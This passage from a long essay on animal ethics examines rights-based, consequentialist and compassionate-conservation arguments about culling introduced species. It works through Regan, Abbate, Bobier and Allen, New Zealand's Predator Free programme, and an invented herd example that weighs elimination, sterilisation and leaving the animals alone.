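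Counting the chicks is harder. On the invented island, the expected number of rescued chicks takes six years to match the number of animals poisoned, so the chicks are "the few" if the managers consider one season and "the many" if they consider fifty years. It seems reasonable to count chicks that have not hatched yet, since they will have rights when they do, but the miners' case is no guide here.

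The managers would also have to show that the deaths are comparable. If an albatross chick loses more by dying because it could live much longer, the worse-off principle would favour saving the chick over any number of mice. This argument would be more useful to conservationists than Bobier and Allen's, because the chicks would not need to outnumber the rodents. But it also assumes a forced choice, so it is open to the same objection about animals that were in no danger.

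### Helping animals that people have wronged

Abbate's guardianship principle deals with conflicts that people caused by treating animals unjustly. Her example is Sophia, a lion who now lives in a sanctuary after a circus captured her, declawed her and removed her canine teeth. People owe Sophia care because they wronged her, but she needs meat and cannot hunt, so caring for her means that other animals die.

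Regan's liberty principle allows innocent individuals to avoid becoming worse off than others, even if this harms other innocents, provided that they treat everyone with respect. Abbate extends this to people who act on behalf of an animal that cannot help itself. Under this extension, a guardian must harm other innocents if a dependent victim of injustice would otherwise end up at least as badly off as those innocents would if harmed.

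The sanctuary may not feed Sophia farmed meat, even from a farm that treats its animals kindly, because farmers breed and replace their animals as renewable resources. It may be able to shoot wild deer, if three conditions hold:

- The deer are not victims of injustice themselves.
- Sophia cannot survive without the meat.
- Death would be at least as bad for Sophia as for each deer.

Abbate acknowledges that the last condition may not be met. A healthy deer can forage, mate and perhaps raise fawns, while Sophia cannot hunt and may have no other lions for company.

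The comparison weighs Sophia against one deer at a time, but she would eat many over the years. A guardian may therefore kill many animals to keep one alive, which is hard to reconcile with the equal inherent value of the deer. Someone who believes that past injustice creates very strong duties might accept this.

If the principle covered seabirds, it could justify poisoning rats even where the rats outnumbered the chicks. Wild seabirds do not depend on people as Sophia does, but Abbate also discusses Palmer's view that people who displace coyotes by building houses make them vulnerable and so owe them help. Bringing rats to an island makes seabirds vulnerable in a similar way. But the rats are also there only because of people, and they did nothing to deserve being killed.

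### Calling animals "invasive"

In *Don't Demean "Invasives"*, Abbate and Fischer (2019) object to how conservationists classify the animals they kill. In 2019 Florida's wildlife agency urged homeowners to kill green iguanas on their property "whenever possible". People had brought the iguanas to Florida, apparently as pets. The agency had some evidence that the iguanas might harm native snails and butterflies, but many of its complaints were about damaged sidewalks and seawalls, and droppings in swimming pools.

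Abbate and Fischer borrow a theory of discrimination from Deborah Hellman. On this theory, drawing a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans some of them. To demean people is to treat them as less worthy than others in a way that has the power to put them down. A landlord who rents only to white people wrongs Black applicants even though none of them had a right to the apartment. Whether a distinction demeans depends partly on its history.

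Applied to animals, the theory gives a reason to avoid the word "invasive", because people have long used it to justify mass killing. In Australia, people used cane toads as golf and cricket balls. When a government agency uses the word, ordinary people may reasonably believe that killing the animals is not wrong.

An iguana cannot know what people call it, but Abbate and Fischer reply that unequal treatment can be wrong even if the victim does not recognise it, as is true of people. It is less clear that iguanas can be demeaned, since they have no standing in a human community to lose. The more convincing complaint, which a consequentialist could also make, is that the label makes people stop asking whether they have a good enough reason to kill.

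Abbate and Fischer do not claim that killing introduced animals is always wrong. Suppose iguanas were each eating thousands of tree frogs, both species descended from abandoned pets, and nobody could move either species or control the iguanas' breeding. They think the miniride principle could favour killing the iguanas, as innocent threats. These iguanas would be safe if left alone, and people created the conflict, so the example fits the looser reading of the principle that Bobier and Allen need, but fits poorly with Abbate's earlier paper.

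Abbate and Fischer require conservationists to "kill equally". New Zealand's weka are a good test because they are native birds that eat shearwater chicks, as rats do. A manager who would poison rats but would not consider killing weka to prevent as many deaths treats them unequally. Most conservationists would answer that the weka belong there, but Abbate and Fischer don't think that is a reason to value a weka's life more than a rat's.

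### Permitting more or less than Regan

In *Animal Rights and the Duty to Harm*, Abbate (2020) goes further in supporting intervention. She argues that people may sometimes intentionally harm animals to prevent serious harm to others, and that this is compatible with respecting the animals they harm. Bobier and Allen quote her principle that a basic harm to one individual should not count for as much as basic harms to two or more. Respect then requires taking into account how many are harmed, since treating two deaths as no worse than one seems to ignore one of the victims.

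Without further limits, the principle would also favour the surgeon. But Abbate sets conditions, and she is concerned with harm necessary to prevent intolerable injustices to other animals. Rats eating chicks would meet that description only if human responsibility for the rats makes the chicks' deaths an injustice and not merely a misfortune.

Abbate's paper on neutering cats defends a milder intervention. The philosopher David Boonin had argued that animal rights theorists must oppose neutering, because it harms a cat to benefit others. Abbate replies that trapping, neutering and releasing cats does a lesser harm to some to prevent hunger, disease and early death in others, and that the worse-off principle can even make it obligatory. Her argument is strongest for cats that are already alive and would suffer from overcrowding. It is harder to say that neutering protects kittens by preventing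 their births. Neutered cats also keep hunting, so the method would do little at first for bilbies.

Kapembwa starts from Regan's theory and permits less. He argues that wild animals own their habitats and that people may not kill them as a resource. People may kill them to control their populations only if this is needed to prevent an ecological catastrophe, which he thinks is unlikely to arise.

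But Kapembwa also holds that people who make wild animals more vulnerable acquire a duty to protect them, which may include protecting them from predators. On an island where people introduced rats, managers could meet that duty without killing the rats by fencing a colony or moving the birds. If neither worked, they would have to let the rats keep eating chicks unless the loss of the colony amounted to a catastrophe.

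## Compassionate conservation and the rule "first, do no harm"

Compassionate conservationists would also try a fence before poison, but many start from the virtue of compassion instead of a theory of rights. They ask how someone who cares about each animal would protect a species. Some critics reply that such a person would let species die out, and others argue that the person would end up killing as many rats as anyone else.

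### What the movement holds

The movement grew out of a 2008 workshop at the University of British Columbia and a conference at Oxford. Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues (2018), in *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*, set out its four principles:

- First, do no harm. People should be slow to intervene, because even doing nothing may be better than risking more harm than good.
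- Individuals matter. A wild animal has value in itself, and not only as a member of a population.
- Inclusivity. An animal's value does not depend on whether its species is rare or common, native or introduced, or useful to people.
- Peaceful coexistence. When people and wildlife come into conflict, people should first consider changing their own behaviour.

Wallach and colleagues accept that species and ecosystems also have value in themselves. They object to conservationists who consider only that value and treat each animal as a replaceable specimen.

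The principles count against killing predators to save endangered prey, killing introduced animals to save native ones, and paying for conservation with trophy hunting. Wallach and colleagues also criticise people who kill animals for population research or breed them in zoos for conservation. They prefer methods such as guard dogs and praise a project in which dogs protected a colony of little penguins from foxes.

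Supporters disagree about some of the alternatives to killing. Coghlan and Cardilini (2022) compare supporters' published positions in *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate*. Some accept temporary fences, while others object that animals inside an enclosure multiply until they starve or someone culls them. Bekoff accepts euthanasia for an animal that faces prolonged suffering and almost certain death.

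As part of the movement's case, Wallach and colleagues cite a 2007 review of Australian programmes that culled medium-sized and large wild mammals. In 68% of them nobody monitored the culled species or the species the cull was meant to help, and fewer than 3% followed basic experimental design. A manager who doesn't count bilbies can't know whether killing cats saved any. But poor monitoring is as much a reason to monitor culls better as to end them.

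Wallach and colleagues also point to India, which generally prohibits hunting and has kept nearly all its large predators despite its huge human population. India shows that a country can keep its predators while prohibiting most hunting, but a single case isn't enough to establish that compassion was the cause.

### Constraint, presumption or aspiration

"First, do no harm" comes from medicine, where it allows some harms. Surgeons may cut patients open for the patients' own good, but they may not kill one patient for organs that would save others. Culling is more like killing for organs, because the animals that die are not the ones that benefit, while putting down a badly injured deer is more like surgery. Applied unchanged to conservation, the rule would therefore allow euthanasia and forbid culling. Coghlan and Cardilini warn against copying it exactly, since doctors have special duties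 to their patients.

Some supporters treat the rule as a constraint. Bobier and Allen quote Bekoff as saying that "killing is not an option". In *Consequences Matter* (2019), Johnson, Adams and colleagues report that Wallach has confirmed that she finds all killing for conservation unacceptable.

Other supporters have only a strong presumption against killing. Coghlan and Cardilini describe the threshold for killing sentient animals as "relatively high" among compassionate conservationists and relatively low among traditional ones. They also suggest that some supporters may accept killing as a rare last resort if it is nearly certain to save an endangered species. Requiring near certainty could exclude more culls than the high threshold does, since even island eradications, which usually succeed, are not that reliable.

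On a third reading, the rule describes good character. Wallach and colleagues call their principles "an aspiration" for how compassionate people should treat wild animals. This reading belongs to virtue ethics, the view that the right act is the one a person of good character would do. Cantens (2024), in *Currents in Conservation*, defends it and treats the rule as a rule of thumb. On this view, causing suffering is always a reason against a plan, but managers still have to judge whether other reasons are stronger.

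If a ban on killing would doom a seabird species, that is an argument against treating "first, do no harm" as a constraint, but not against treating it as a rule of thumb, which allows exceptions. Supporters who fall back on the rule of thumb, however, can no longer condemn a cull merely because it breaks the rule.

### The case against the movement

Griffin, Callen and colleagues (2020), in *Compassionate Conservation Clashes With Conservation Biology*, argue that compassionate conservation could damage native biodiversity more than any conservation action so far and cause more harm to individual animals than it prevents. Cantens quotes Callen, Hayward and others who dismiss it as animal liberation "dressed up as conservation".

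Johnson and colleagues give examples of what happens when people don't intervene. Thousands of feral horses starved in Australia after people failed to cull them. Cane toads, which people have spread around the world, poison the predators that eat them, yet compassionate conservationists oppose new methods of controlling the toads. Advice not to intervene when unsure is not much help, because the results of doing nothing may be just as hard to predict as the results of acting.

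Coghlan and Cardilini reply that the movement does not recommend doing nothing. Its supporters want to restore habitat, protect top predators and reduce damaging activities such as extensive animal farming. That answers the charge in general, but these measures would do little for the birds on an island where the habitat is intact and mice are eating them.

When a population shrinks, the remaining animals can also suffer. Beausoleil (2020), in *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist*, points out that animals may need enough companions to stay safe from predators and enough genetic variety to avoid disease. People who care only about individuals therefore have some reason to protect populations, though not every species.

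Hampton and colleagues complain that opponents of culling give too little weight to indirect harms. The same complaint applies to some of the movement's own proposals. Wallach, for example, wants Australians to stop killing dingoes, partly because dingoes kill smaller predators such as foxes. A fox killed by a dingo may well suffer more than one shot by a marksman. Supporters can answer that people who leave dingoes alone allow foxes to die but do not kill them. That answer does not work for people who release predators on an island to kill the goats there.

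Guard dogs can cause hidden harm too. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of farms that used dogs to protect livestock so that farmers would not need to kill predators. For some predator species, the dogs and farmers together killed more animals than before.

Wallach and colleagues say that conservationists who kill animals treat them as mere means, like hammers. Johnson and colleagues answer with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of two scientists who experiment on animals. One ignores the animals' suffering and the other takes care to minimise it, and only the first treats them merely as means. The example may show that careful conservationists don't treat animals as mere means, but it doesn't answer Regan's complaint that animals are treated as receptacles of value, because a manager can take great care to minimise a mouse's pain and still kill it for a better total outcome.

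Griffin and colleagues also distrust compassion itself. They cite research showing that people give more to help one identified victim than to help many anonymous ones. In one study, people were less willing to send aid that would save 4,500 lives in Rwandan refugee camps when more people in the camps were at risk. Similarly, someone looking at one trapped fox may forget the hundreds of animals it would have eaten.

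This is a reasonable warning, but the bias can also favour culls. Griffin and colleagues themselves complain that whales get more attention than they deserve, and a charismatic endangered bird could get the same advantage over rats. They add that people who refuse to kill one to save five rely more on emotion, while people who would kill the one rely more on deliberate reasoning. That describes how people reach these judgments but doesn't show which are correct.

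They also write that when someone kills a fox, the prey it would have eaten is undoubtedly safe from that fox. However, another fox may move in and eat the same prey.

### Whether a compassionate manager would kill anyway

Bobier and Allen think the movement's principles lead to roughly the same culls as consequentialism. Besides their argument from the miniride principle, they make one about virtue, most fully in *The virtue of compassion in compassionate conservation* (2022). They borrow an example from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, in which a kind person finds a hopelessly injured bird and wrings its neck. Wringing a bird's neck is usually cruel, but here it is compassionate.

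Bobier and Allen say that conservationists regularly face "tragic situations", in which animals will suffer whatever anyone does. If managers leave feral camels alone in Australia, the camels may damage the land until they and other animals starve. Contraception takes time to work, and shooting kills camels. A compassionate manager cares about all these animals, including those that nobody harms on purpose, and so would choose the option with the least harm. A consequentialist would make the same choice, but might not grieve over it.

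Bobier and Allen support this with an exchange about Australia's rabbits. Wallach argued that killing rabbits had not solved the country's environmental problems and that dingoes could limit their numbers. The researcher Peter Fleming replied that viruses, poison and shooting had allowed plants to recover for twenty years and had saved endangered mammals. Bobier and Allen infer that the two sides disagree about which methods work, not about ethics.

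The injured bird is a poor model for a cull because the person who kills it does so for its own sake, whereas the managers of the invented island would kill mice for the sake of chicks. Compassion also does not always require choosing the least harm. A compassionate surgeon, for example, would not kill one patient for organs to save several others.

Bobier and Allen therefore need a reason to treat animals differently from people. They think that sentience comes in degrees, and that compassion demands less of us towards mice than towards apes, and less towards apes than towards people. Wallach and others disagree with them about ethics, arguing in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* (2020) that sentient animals are persons. Coghlan and Cardilini object that critics often take it for granted that animals matter much less than people, which is part of what is in dispute.

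The rabbit exchange doesn't show otherwise. People with different values often argue about facts because facts might persuade the other side. To find out whether Wallach's objection depends on killing being ineffective, we would have to ask about a case where killing works. The statement that Johnson and colleagues report suggests that the objection would remain.

Bobier and Allen's argument works better against supporters who treat "first, do no harm" as a presumption or a rule of thumb, because those supporters do have to weigh harms. Cantens replies that weighing harms is only part of the decision, since managers first have to notice them. Someone who regards rats as vermin may never ask how long they take to die, and so may leave the rats' pain out of the calculation.

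This is a good reason for managers to be compassionate, but a consequentialist can accept it, since a calculation of outcomes should include the rats' pain. Cantens also concedes that people may need the more impersonal reasoning of justice to settle competing claims. A compassionate manager might notice 100,000 mice and still not know how many chicks must be saved to justify killing the mice.

### Moral residue

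The movement's most distinctive idea is moral residue, an obligation left unmet after a manager's decision. In *The moral residue of conservation*, Batavia, Nelson and Wallach observe that conservationists often assume an act must be either right or wrong. They think that in some conflicts every option, including doing nothing, breaks a serious obligation, and that a good person responds to the unmet obligation with grief.

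Suppose you promise to meet a friend but take an injured stranger to hospital instead. You are right to break the promise, but you still owe your friend an explanation. If you felt you owed nothing, you would not be taking the promise seriously.

Cantens says that a manager who deliberately harms animals in such a conflict does something wrong, even though it is also the right thing to do in the circumstances. Bobier and Allen disagree. They hold that an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in that situation, so a manager who kills justifiably does nothing wrong, but may still grieve.

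The promise example suggests that this objection need not refute the idea of residue. You did nothing wrong by going to the hospital, but you still owed your friend something. Likewise, a cull could be entirely right and still leave the managers with a duty of repair, provided the animals had a claim against them.

### New Zealand's plan to eradicate its predators

Cantens tests the movement's ideas on New Zealand's Predator Free programme, which targets rats, stoats and possums. About 74% of the country's land bird species and 94% of its reptile species are threatened or at risk of becoming so. Cantens sets aside habitat loss, another major cause, and accepts that no available method protects the native animals without harming the predators. Cantens therefore criticises the attitudes of the people carrying out the policy, not the policy itself.

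The Department of Conservation relies heavily on 1080, the same poison Australia uses against cats. Animals that eat it may vomit and convulse for 4 to 12 hours before their hearts and lungs fail. In 2012, researchers reviewed what the department and the pest control agencies had published about 1080 and found nothing on whether the animals might suffer inhumanely.

Cantens then looks at how people portray possums. New Zealanders often call them invaders, although people brought them to the country to start a fur industry. A pamphlet advising parents on how to teach children about possums showed one lurking behind leaves with long teeth and claws, and included the warning that "the possum busters are coming". At some rural school events, children have competed to throw dead possums the farthest or to dress one in the best outfit. One principal defended the dressing-up by saying that we dress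 dead people too. Cantens answers that we dress dead people out of respect for their dignity, but the possum is dressed up as a joke.

Cantens argues that if these attitudes are typical of the programme, the conservationists who run it are helping to teach children callousness. But most of the evidence is older than the programme, which the government announced in 2016. The review and the principal's remark date from 2012 and the pamphlet from 2015. Only a 2017 photograph of a contest is more recent, and schools organise those contests, not the department. The examples show that some New Zealanders found dead possums funny, but they are weak evidence of how the programme's staff regard the animals they kill.

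In November 2025, after Cantens wrote, the government announced that it would add feral cats to the plan's list of targets. This may make it harder for people to think of the targets as villains, since many New Zealanders live with a cat. The government also decided that year to close Predator Free 2050 Limited, the company that funded large eradication projects, and to hand its work to the Department of Conservation. Rats, stoats and possums were still widespread on both main islands.

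A consequentialist could also object to the possum contests, because children who learn to laugh at dead possums may be crueller to live ones. If the contests had no such effects, the consequentialist would have no objection, but Cantens would still think it unjust to treat the possum as a prop.

### Whether residue changes what managers do

Consequentialists can welcome grief too. Managers who hate killing will probably look harder for alternatives and check more carefully whether a cull has worked. But consequentialists welcome grief only as far as it does good. Griffin and colleagues note that very empathetic people are more prone to depression and anxiety, so a trapper who mourned every stoat might suffer for it and give up the job. So far, the two sides differ only in their attitude to grief that helps no animals. A consequentialist would advise the trapper to feel less of it, while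 Batavia and colleagues think grief is worthwhile even when it does not affect policy.

The duty of repair could make a practical difference, but it rarely does after an eradication, because the poisoned mice are dead and cannot be compensated. Batavia and colleagues suggest that conservationists should instead try to avoid facing the same choice again. They could inspect ships to keep rats off other islands, for example, or develop a poison that kills faster. A consequentialist would support both measures even without a duty of repair.

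Repair matters more when some victims survive. Suppose marksmen cull kangaroos and leave 20 orphaned young, and the agency can afford either to hand-rear them or to build a fence that would save 200 other animals. A consequentialist would build the fence and have the orphans killed, as Hampton and colleagues propose. Someone who believes in moral residue has a reason to rear the orphans that doesn't depend on how many animals each option would save, because the agency orphaned them.

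That reason may not be strong enough to outweigh 200 lives. But if the agency accepts it, the cost of the cull includes rearing the orphans. Shooting kangaroos cost less than fertility control or relocation, but rearing orphans would narrow that gap and, in some herds, might close it. The agency would then have less reason to shoot.

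## The test case of eliminating a species to prevent its hunting

Real culls mix so many facts together that two people who disagree about one may not know why. The puzzle about hunting is simpler, so it is useful for comparing views. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Hunting these animals is bad.
2. We should minimise what is bad.
3. Eliminating the species would minimise the hunting of it.
4. So we should eliminate the species.

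Someone who presents this argument probably wants to embarrass people who object to hunting, not to eliminate the animals. *Animal Ethics and the Argument from Absurdity* (Aaltola, 2010) describes this style of criticism, in which critics reject arguments for the value, equality or rights of animals because the conclusions seem absurd, even when the theory behind them is consistent.

### Turning an objection into a goal

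Premise 2 turns an objection to an act into a goal. Someone who thinks hunting is wrong can refuse to hunt, and try to persuade other people to stop, without thinking of hunting as a quantity to reduce. Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights" turns rights into a goal in the same way.

Premise 2 is true of many bad things, which makes it sound harmless. Doctors minimised smallpox by eradicating it, for example, and nothing valuable was lost. The premise becomes a problem when the bad thing is something people do to a good thing. Persuading everyone never to make promises would minimise broken promises, but then nobody would keep a promise either.

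The word "should" in premise 2 can also be read in two ways. If it means that we always have some reason to reduce what is bad, the argument shows only that we have some reason to eliminate the species, and better reasons may outweigh it. A consequentialist can accept that. The argument reaches its full conclusion only if premise 2 means that we should minimise what is bad whatever else we lose, and few people believe that about any bad thing.

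Premise 3 is a factual claim that depends on two conditions. The first is that no hunting ban would work completely. A ban that everyone obeyed would end hunting with the animals still alive. The second is that hunters do not move on to another species. If they do, someone who wants to minimise all hunting would have to eliminate that species too, and so on until nothing worth hunting remained.

### Eliminating the killers

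Some philosophers have seriously considered eliminating species to prevent killing by predators, rather than by human hunters. In *The Meat Eaters*, McMahan (2010) asks whether we ought to arrange the gradual extinction of carnivorous species and replace them with herbivorous ones, if we could. In an extract from the essay published by the National Humanities Center (2010), he concedes that it would be unwise to try this now, because eliminating species could have unforeseeable and catastrophic effects. Without predators, for example, herbivores might multiply until they ran out of food.

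In *Painlessly Killing Predators*, Bramble argues that painlessly killing all predators might one day be justifiable, because each predator's death would save many prey and the prey would no longer live in fear. Bramble borrows a comparison from the economist Tyler Cowen, who points out that we stop a human killer even if the killer is insane and cannot help it. The argument assumes that people could control the effects on ecosystems, and Bramble accepts that we may never be confident enough of that.

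McMahan and Bramble both consider removing predators for the sake of their prey, whereas the test case eliminates the hunted animals themselves. If we apply Cowen's comparison to deer hunting, it gives us a reason to stop the hunters but no reason to shoot the deer. Bramble's prey would live on without predators, but eliminating the deer would leave none to benefit from the end of hunting.

### An invented herd

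This example is invented. A species has 1,000 members, all in one place. Each year 100 animals are born and 100 die, including 30 that hunters kill. Its managers can't stop the hunters. They can either leave the animals alone or kill all of them at once without pain, and they compare the two outcomes over 100 years.

If the managers leave the herd alone, hunters will kill 3,000 animals. If the managers eliminate the herd, they will kill 1,000 animals and hunters will kill none.

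Someone who wants to minimise hunting, and doesn't count the managers' killing as hunting, would eliminate the herd even when planning only one year ahead. Someone who wants to minimise all killing by people must also count the 1,000 animals the managers would kill. Hunters take about 33 years to kill that many, so this person would spare the herd when planning for 30 years and eliminate it when planning for 40. It seems strange that the decision should depend on the length of the plan, since the managers would do the same thing to the same animals in either case.

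Suppose wardens enforcing a partial ban could cut hunting from 30 animals a year to three. Hunters would then take about 333 years to kill as many animals as eliminating the herd would, so someone who counts all killing would choose the ban unless they planned further ahead than that. Someone who counts only hunting would still eliminate the herd, to prevent the remaining three hunting deaths a year.

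Over the century, 7,000 animals in the herd die without a hunter killing them. Eliminating the herd would reduce that number to zero, so someone who wanted as many animals as possible to live and die that way would leave the herd alone. An objection to hunting can therefore lead to goals other than the one in premise 2, which is fully met when no animals are left.

### Counting the lives as well as the deaths

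None of these goals accounts for what the animals' lives are worth to them. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 to an animal, after allowing for ordinary hardship and eventual natural death. A death caused by a hunter is 5 worse than a natural death, because hunters frighten and sometimes wound the animals they kill. A painless killing does a harm of 1, for the distress of the animal's last minutes. This excludes the lost years of life, which are counted separately.

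Compared with leaving the herd alone, elimination has three effects over 100 years:

- It prevents 3,000 deaths at hunters' hands, a gain of 15,000.
- It kills 1,000 animals painlessly, a loss of 1,000.
- It prevents 100,000 years of life, a loss of 100,000.

The total is 15,000 − 1,000 − 100,000 = −86,000, so someone who holds the total view would firmly reject elimination. Planning further ahead makes the total more negative, because each extra year prevents 150 units of harm from hunting but loses 1,000 units of life. For someone who counts only killings, planning further ahead makes elimination look better.

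The result could change if the invented values are wrong. If a year of life is worth *v*, elimination scores 14,000 − 100,000*v*, which is positive only if *v* is less than 0.14. If a year of life is still worth 1, a death caused by a hunter would have to count as a harm of about 34 to make elimination worthwhile. That is more than three times the value of an average life in this herd, which lasts ten years.

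A low value for *v* is much harder to rule out. Knutsson (2019) reports that two specialists, an agricultural economist and an animal welfare expert, rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The economist gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and dairy cows a 4, while the welfare expert gave them −8 and 0. If specialists disagree this much about some of the most closely studied animals, nobody can say with confidence whether a year of a wild deer's life is worth more than 0.14 on the scale used here.

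The herd's slow breeding also makes elimination look worse than it would for many species. John and Sebo cite the Atlantic cod, which lays about two million eggs a year, of which on average about one becomes an adult. If the young fish can suffer, most cod lives consist mainly of dying. If the females in the invented herd together bore 900 more young each year, and all of these died within days, causing 1 unit of harm each, elimination would prevent another 90,000 units of harm over the century and come out 4,000 units ahead.

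John and Sebo call this way of thinking the "Logic of the Logger". They reject it for now, partly because they predict that people who exterminate animals will come to see them as expendable and then treat other animals worse.

John and Sebo's evidence for this prediction about extermination comes from studies of eating meat. In one, people who had just eaten dried beef rated a cow's claim to moral concern at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, while people who had eaten nuts rated it at 6.08. The difference is modest and comes from a different activity, so it only weakly supports the prediction. John and Sebo call their view tentative and say they could change their minds if wild animals' lives turned out to be bad enough.

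### What replaces the herd

The total of −86,000 doesn't count any animals that would replace the herd. Other grazers would probably eat the grass the herd left behind, and hunters might have no interest in those grazers. If 1,000 animals of another species moved in at once and lived equally good lives, elimination would lose no years of life. It would gain 15,000 from the end of hunting and lose 1,000 from the killing, for a total of 14,000. Elimination breaks even if the newcomers have 86% as much total welfare as the herd would have had.

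Someone who holds the total view would then approve of killing the whole herd, although every animal in it had a good life ahead. Knutsson makes the same point about people when he answers the objection that negative utilitarians would approve of painlessly killing everyone on Earth to end suffering. He replies that traditional utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, would approve of killing everyone if the killer could replace them with beings whose total welfare was even slightly greater.

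### The verdicts

The table gives the verdict of seven views on painlessly killing the whole herd.

| What the person cares about or accepts | Eliminate the herd? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising hunting | Yes | Hunters kill none instead of 3,000. |
| Minimising killing by people | Yes, if they plan more than 33 years ahead | People kill 1,000 instead of 3,000. |
| Minimising suffering | Yes | The end of hunting alone saves 14,000 after subtracting the cost of the killing. |
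| Total view | No, unless lives are worth very little or other animals replace the herd | The total is −86,000. |
| Value of species | No, if the species lives nowhere else | The species would be extinct. |
| Strict constraint against killing | No | The managers would kill 1,000 animals. |
| Constraint with a threshold | Yes if the threshold is 2, no if it is 4 | The killing prevents three deaths for each one it causes. |

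Hunting hardly affects the case for elimination for negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. Killing the herd would cause 1,000 units of suffering, and the herd would otherwise live for 100,000 animal-years. Even without hunting, elimination would reduce suffering if the average animal suffered more than 0.01 units a year from hunger, cold, disease and natural death. Negative utilitarians therefore don't need Premise 1, and they could reach the same conclusion about almost any wild species. The total view also supports elimination without hunting if the animals' lives are bad enough.

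Someone who values species has to decide how much. Suppose, for simplicity, that the animals' lives are neutral, so that preventing them is neither good nor bad. Elimination would then be better by 14,000, which is the harm of 2,800 deaths caused by hunters. If a species is worth more than that, the managers should keep it. But if 10,000 animals of the same species live safely in another country, eliminating the herd doesn't threaten the species, so the value of species gives no reason to spare the herd.

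Under the strict constraint, the managers may not kill the 1,000, even though hunters will kill 3,000 if they refuse. Regan's theory leads to the same verdict. On Abbate's reading, the miniride principle does not apply where injustice created the conflict, and Regan considers hunting an injustice, so the principle does not justify killing the 1,000 on the grounds that they are fewer.

Adding a threshold to the constraint can permit elimination again. The managers would kill 1,000 animals and prevent 3,000 deaths, a ratio of 3 to 1, so a threshold of 2 permits the killing. As with the invented island, the ratio rises as the managers plan further ahead, reaching 8 at about 267 years and 100 at about 3,300. A defender of the threshold would probably reply that a prevented death should count only if the animal goes on living, and none of these animals would.

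### Sterilising the herd

All these verdicts concern killing, but the managers could also eliminate the species without killing anything. Suppose they sterilise every animal painlessly and then leave the herd alone. Each animal still has a one in ten chance of dying each year, and hunters still cause three in ten of those deaths. With no births, the herd shrinks by about a tenth each year, and the last animal dies after about 70 years.

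Hunters kill about 300 animals before then, assuming they take fewer as the herd shrinks. If they kept killing 30 a year, the herd would disappear in about 17 years, and they would kill about 500.

| Over 100 years | Leave the herd alone | Kill every animal | Sterilise every animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals hunters kill | 3,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Animals managers kill | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Years of life | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
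| Welfare compared with leaving the herd alone | 0 | −86,000 | −76,500 |

Sterilisation prevents 2,700 deaths from hunting, a gain of 13,500, but it also prevents 90,000 years of life, so the total is −76,500. Someone who holds the total view would still leave the herd alone, but would prefer sterilising it to killing it.

This third option also changes what they would do if a year of life were worth less. They would leave the herd alone if a year were worth more than 0.15, sterilise it if a year were worth between 0.05 and 0.15, and kill it only if a year were worth less than 0.05.

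Someone who wants to minimise killing would prefer sterilisation however far ahead they planned, because the managers kill nothing and the hunters kill fewer animals each year. Someone who only wants to minimise suffering would rather kill the herd. The harm from the 300 deaths that hunters cause would total 1,500, compared with 1,000 for killing every animal painlessly, and the sterilised animals would also keep suffering from hunger and cold.

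Sterilisation does not protect the animals now alive, each of which still has a three in ten chance of being killed by a hunter. The 2,700 deaths that the plan prevents would all have happened to animals that, because of the plan, will never exist. On the account of benefit that Bramble uses, we benefit an animal only if we make it better off than it would otherwise have been, so the plan benefits no animal.

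Bramble thinks that sterilising predators to extinction would be worse for them than killing them painlessly, because many would suffer unbearably from being unable to reproduce and from watching their species die out. In the invented herd, sterilisation leaves the living animals better off than killing them would, by 9,500 in total or 9.5 each. For Bramble to be right about this herd, sterilisation would have to destroy about 95% of the value of an animal's remaining life. That is hard to believe of deer, though the loss might matter more to animals with closer family ties.

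The harm would also depend on the method of sterilisation. Palmer, Pedersen and Sandøe (2018), in *Beyond Castration and Culling*, describe two kinds of vaccine. One blocks a hormone, which suppresses sexual behaviour as well as fertility. The other stops sperm from binding to the egg, so females still behave normally. A manager who wanted to disrupt the animals' lives as little as possible would choose the second.

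### If sterilisation seems wrong too

A constraint against killing does not apply to sterilisation, because the managers kill nothing. The threshold for permitting killing is therefore irrelevant too. Anyone who thinks it would still be wrong to sterilise the species out of existence needs a different reason.

On the total view, one reason against sterilising the herd is that it prevents 90,000 years of life that would have been good for the animals living them. Someone who values species could also object that the species still disappears, only more slowly than if the herd were killed. Palmer and colleagues discuss reasons that concern how people treat the animals, including possible rights to reproduce and to bodily integrity, and the worry that managing animals' fertility makes them less wild. A rights theorist who accepted a right to reproduce would face a constraint against sterilising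 the herd similar to the constraint against killing it.

Changing the example can help someone find out which reason moves them. If sterilising the herd seems acceptable when another herd of the same species is thriving elsewhere, the objection was probably about losing the species. If the objection goes away when the species still disappears but other grazers with equally good lives fill its place, it was about the lost welfare. If the loss seems sad but no longer wrong when a natural infection that nobody could have prevented makes the animals infertile, the objection was to what the managers did.

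These comparisons imperfectly separate objections that all lead to the same refusal in the original case. People may still doubt that the other grazers would be as happy, or feel that one herd does not replace another, and they may have more than one reason for refusing.

### Sterilising a real species to extinction

Sterilisation has already eliminated the New World screwworm from a large part of its range. The larvae of this fly burrow into living animals and eat their flesh. Government programmes have bred screwworms in vast numbers, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from planes, so that wild females mate with sterile males and produce no young. This removed the fly from North America and, until a recent resurgence, from Central America. Genetic changes could make the method cheap enough to use across South America, where the fly remains widespread.

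In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask whether it would be right to drive the New World screwworm fly completely extinct. Most of them find the case compelling, because its larvae cause slow, painful deaths and it does not seem to be vital to its ecosystems. They conclude that deliberate extinction may be acceptable, but "only extremely rarely", and that a species has high but not absolute value.

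Kaebnick and colleagues are more cautious about other species. Some mosquitoes spread malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year. They think the argument for eliminating these mosquitoes is arguably even stronger than for the screwworm, but they see no need to accept it, because people can eliminate the malaria parasite by other means, such as bed nets and vaccines. They also oppose using genetic methods to remove rats or mice from an island if there is a non-negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide, even though these rodents threaten endangered birds.

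By that standard the invented herd should survive. The screwworm is a candidate for extinction because it harms other animals, whereas the herd only attracts hunters. Managers would also have to show that no other method could reduce the hunting, as bed nets and vaccines reduce malaria, but the partial ban would prevent nine in ten of the killings. Kaebnick and colleagues' judgments do not prove that species have value in themselves, and some of their reasons concern human welfare and risk. Still, they do not treat the number of deaths prevented as decisive, since they did not choose the mosquito first.

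## Replies to the test case and what an absurd conclusion proves

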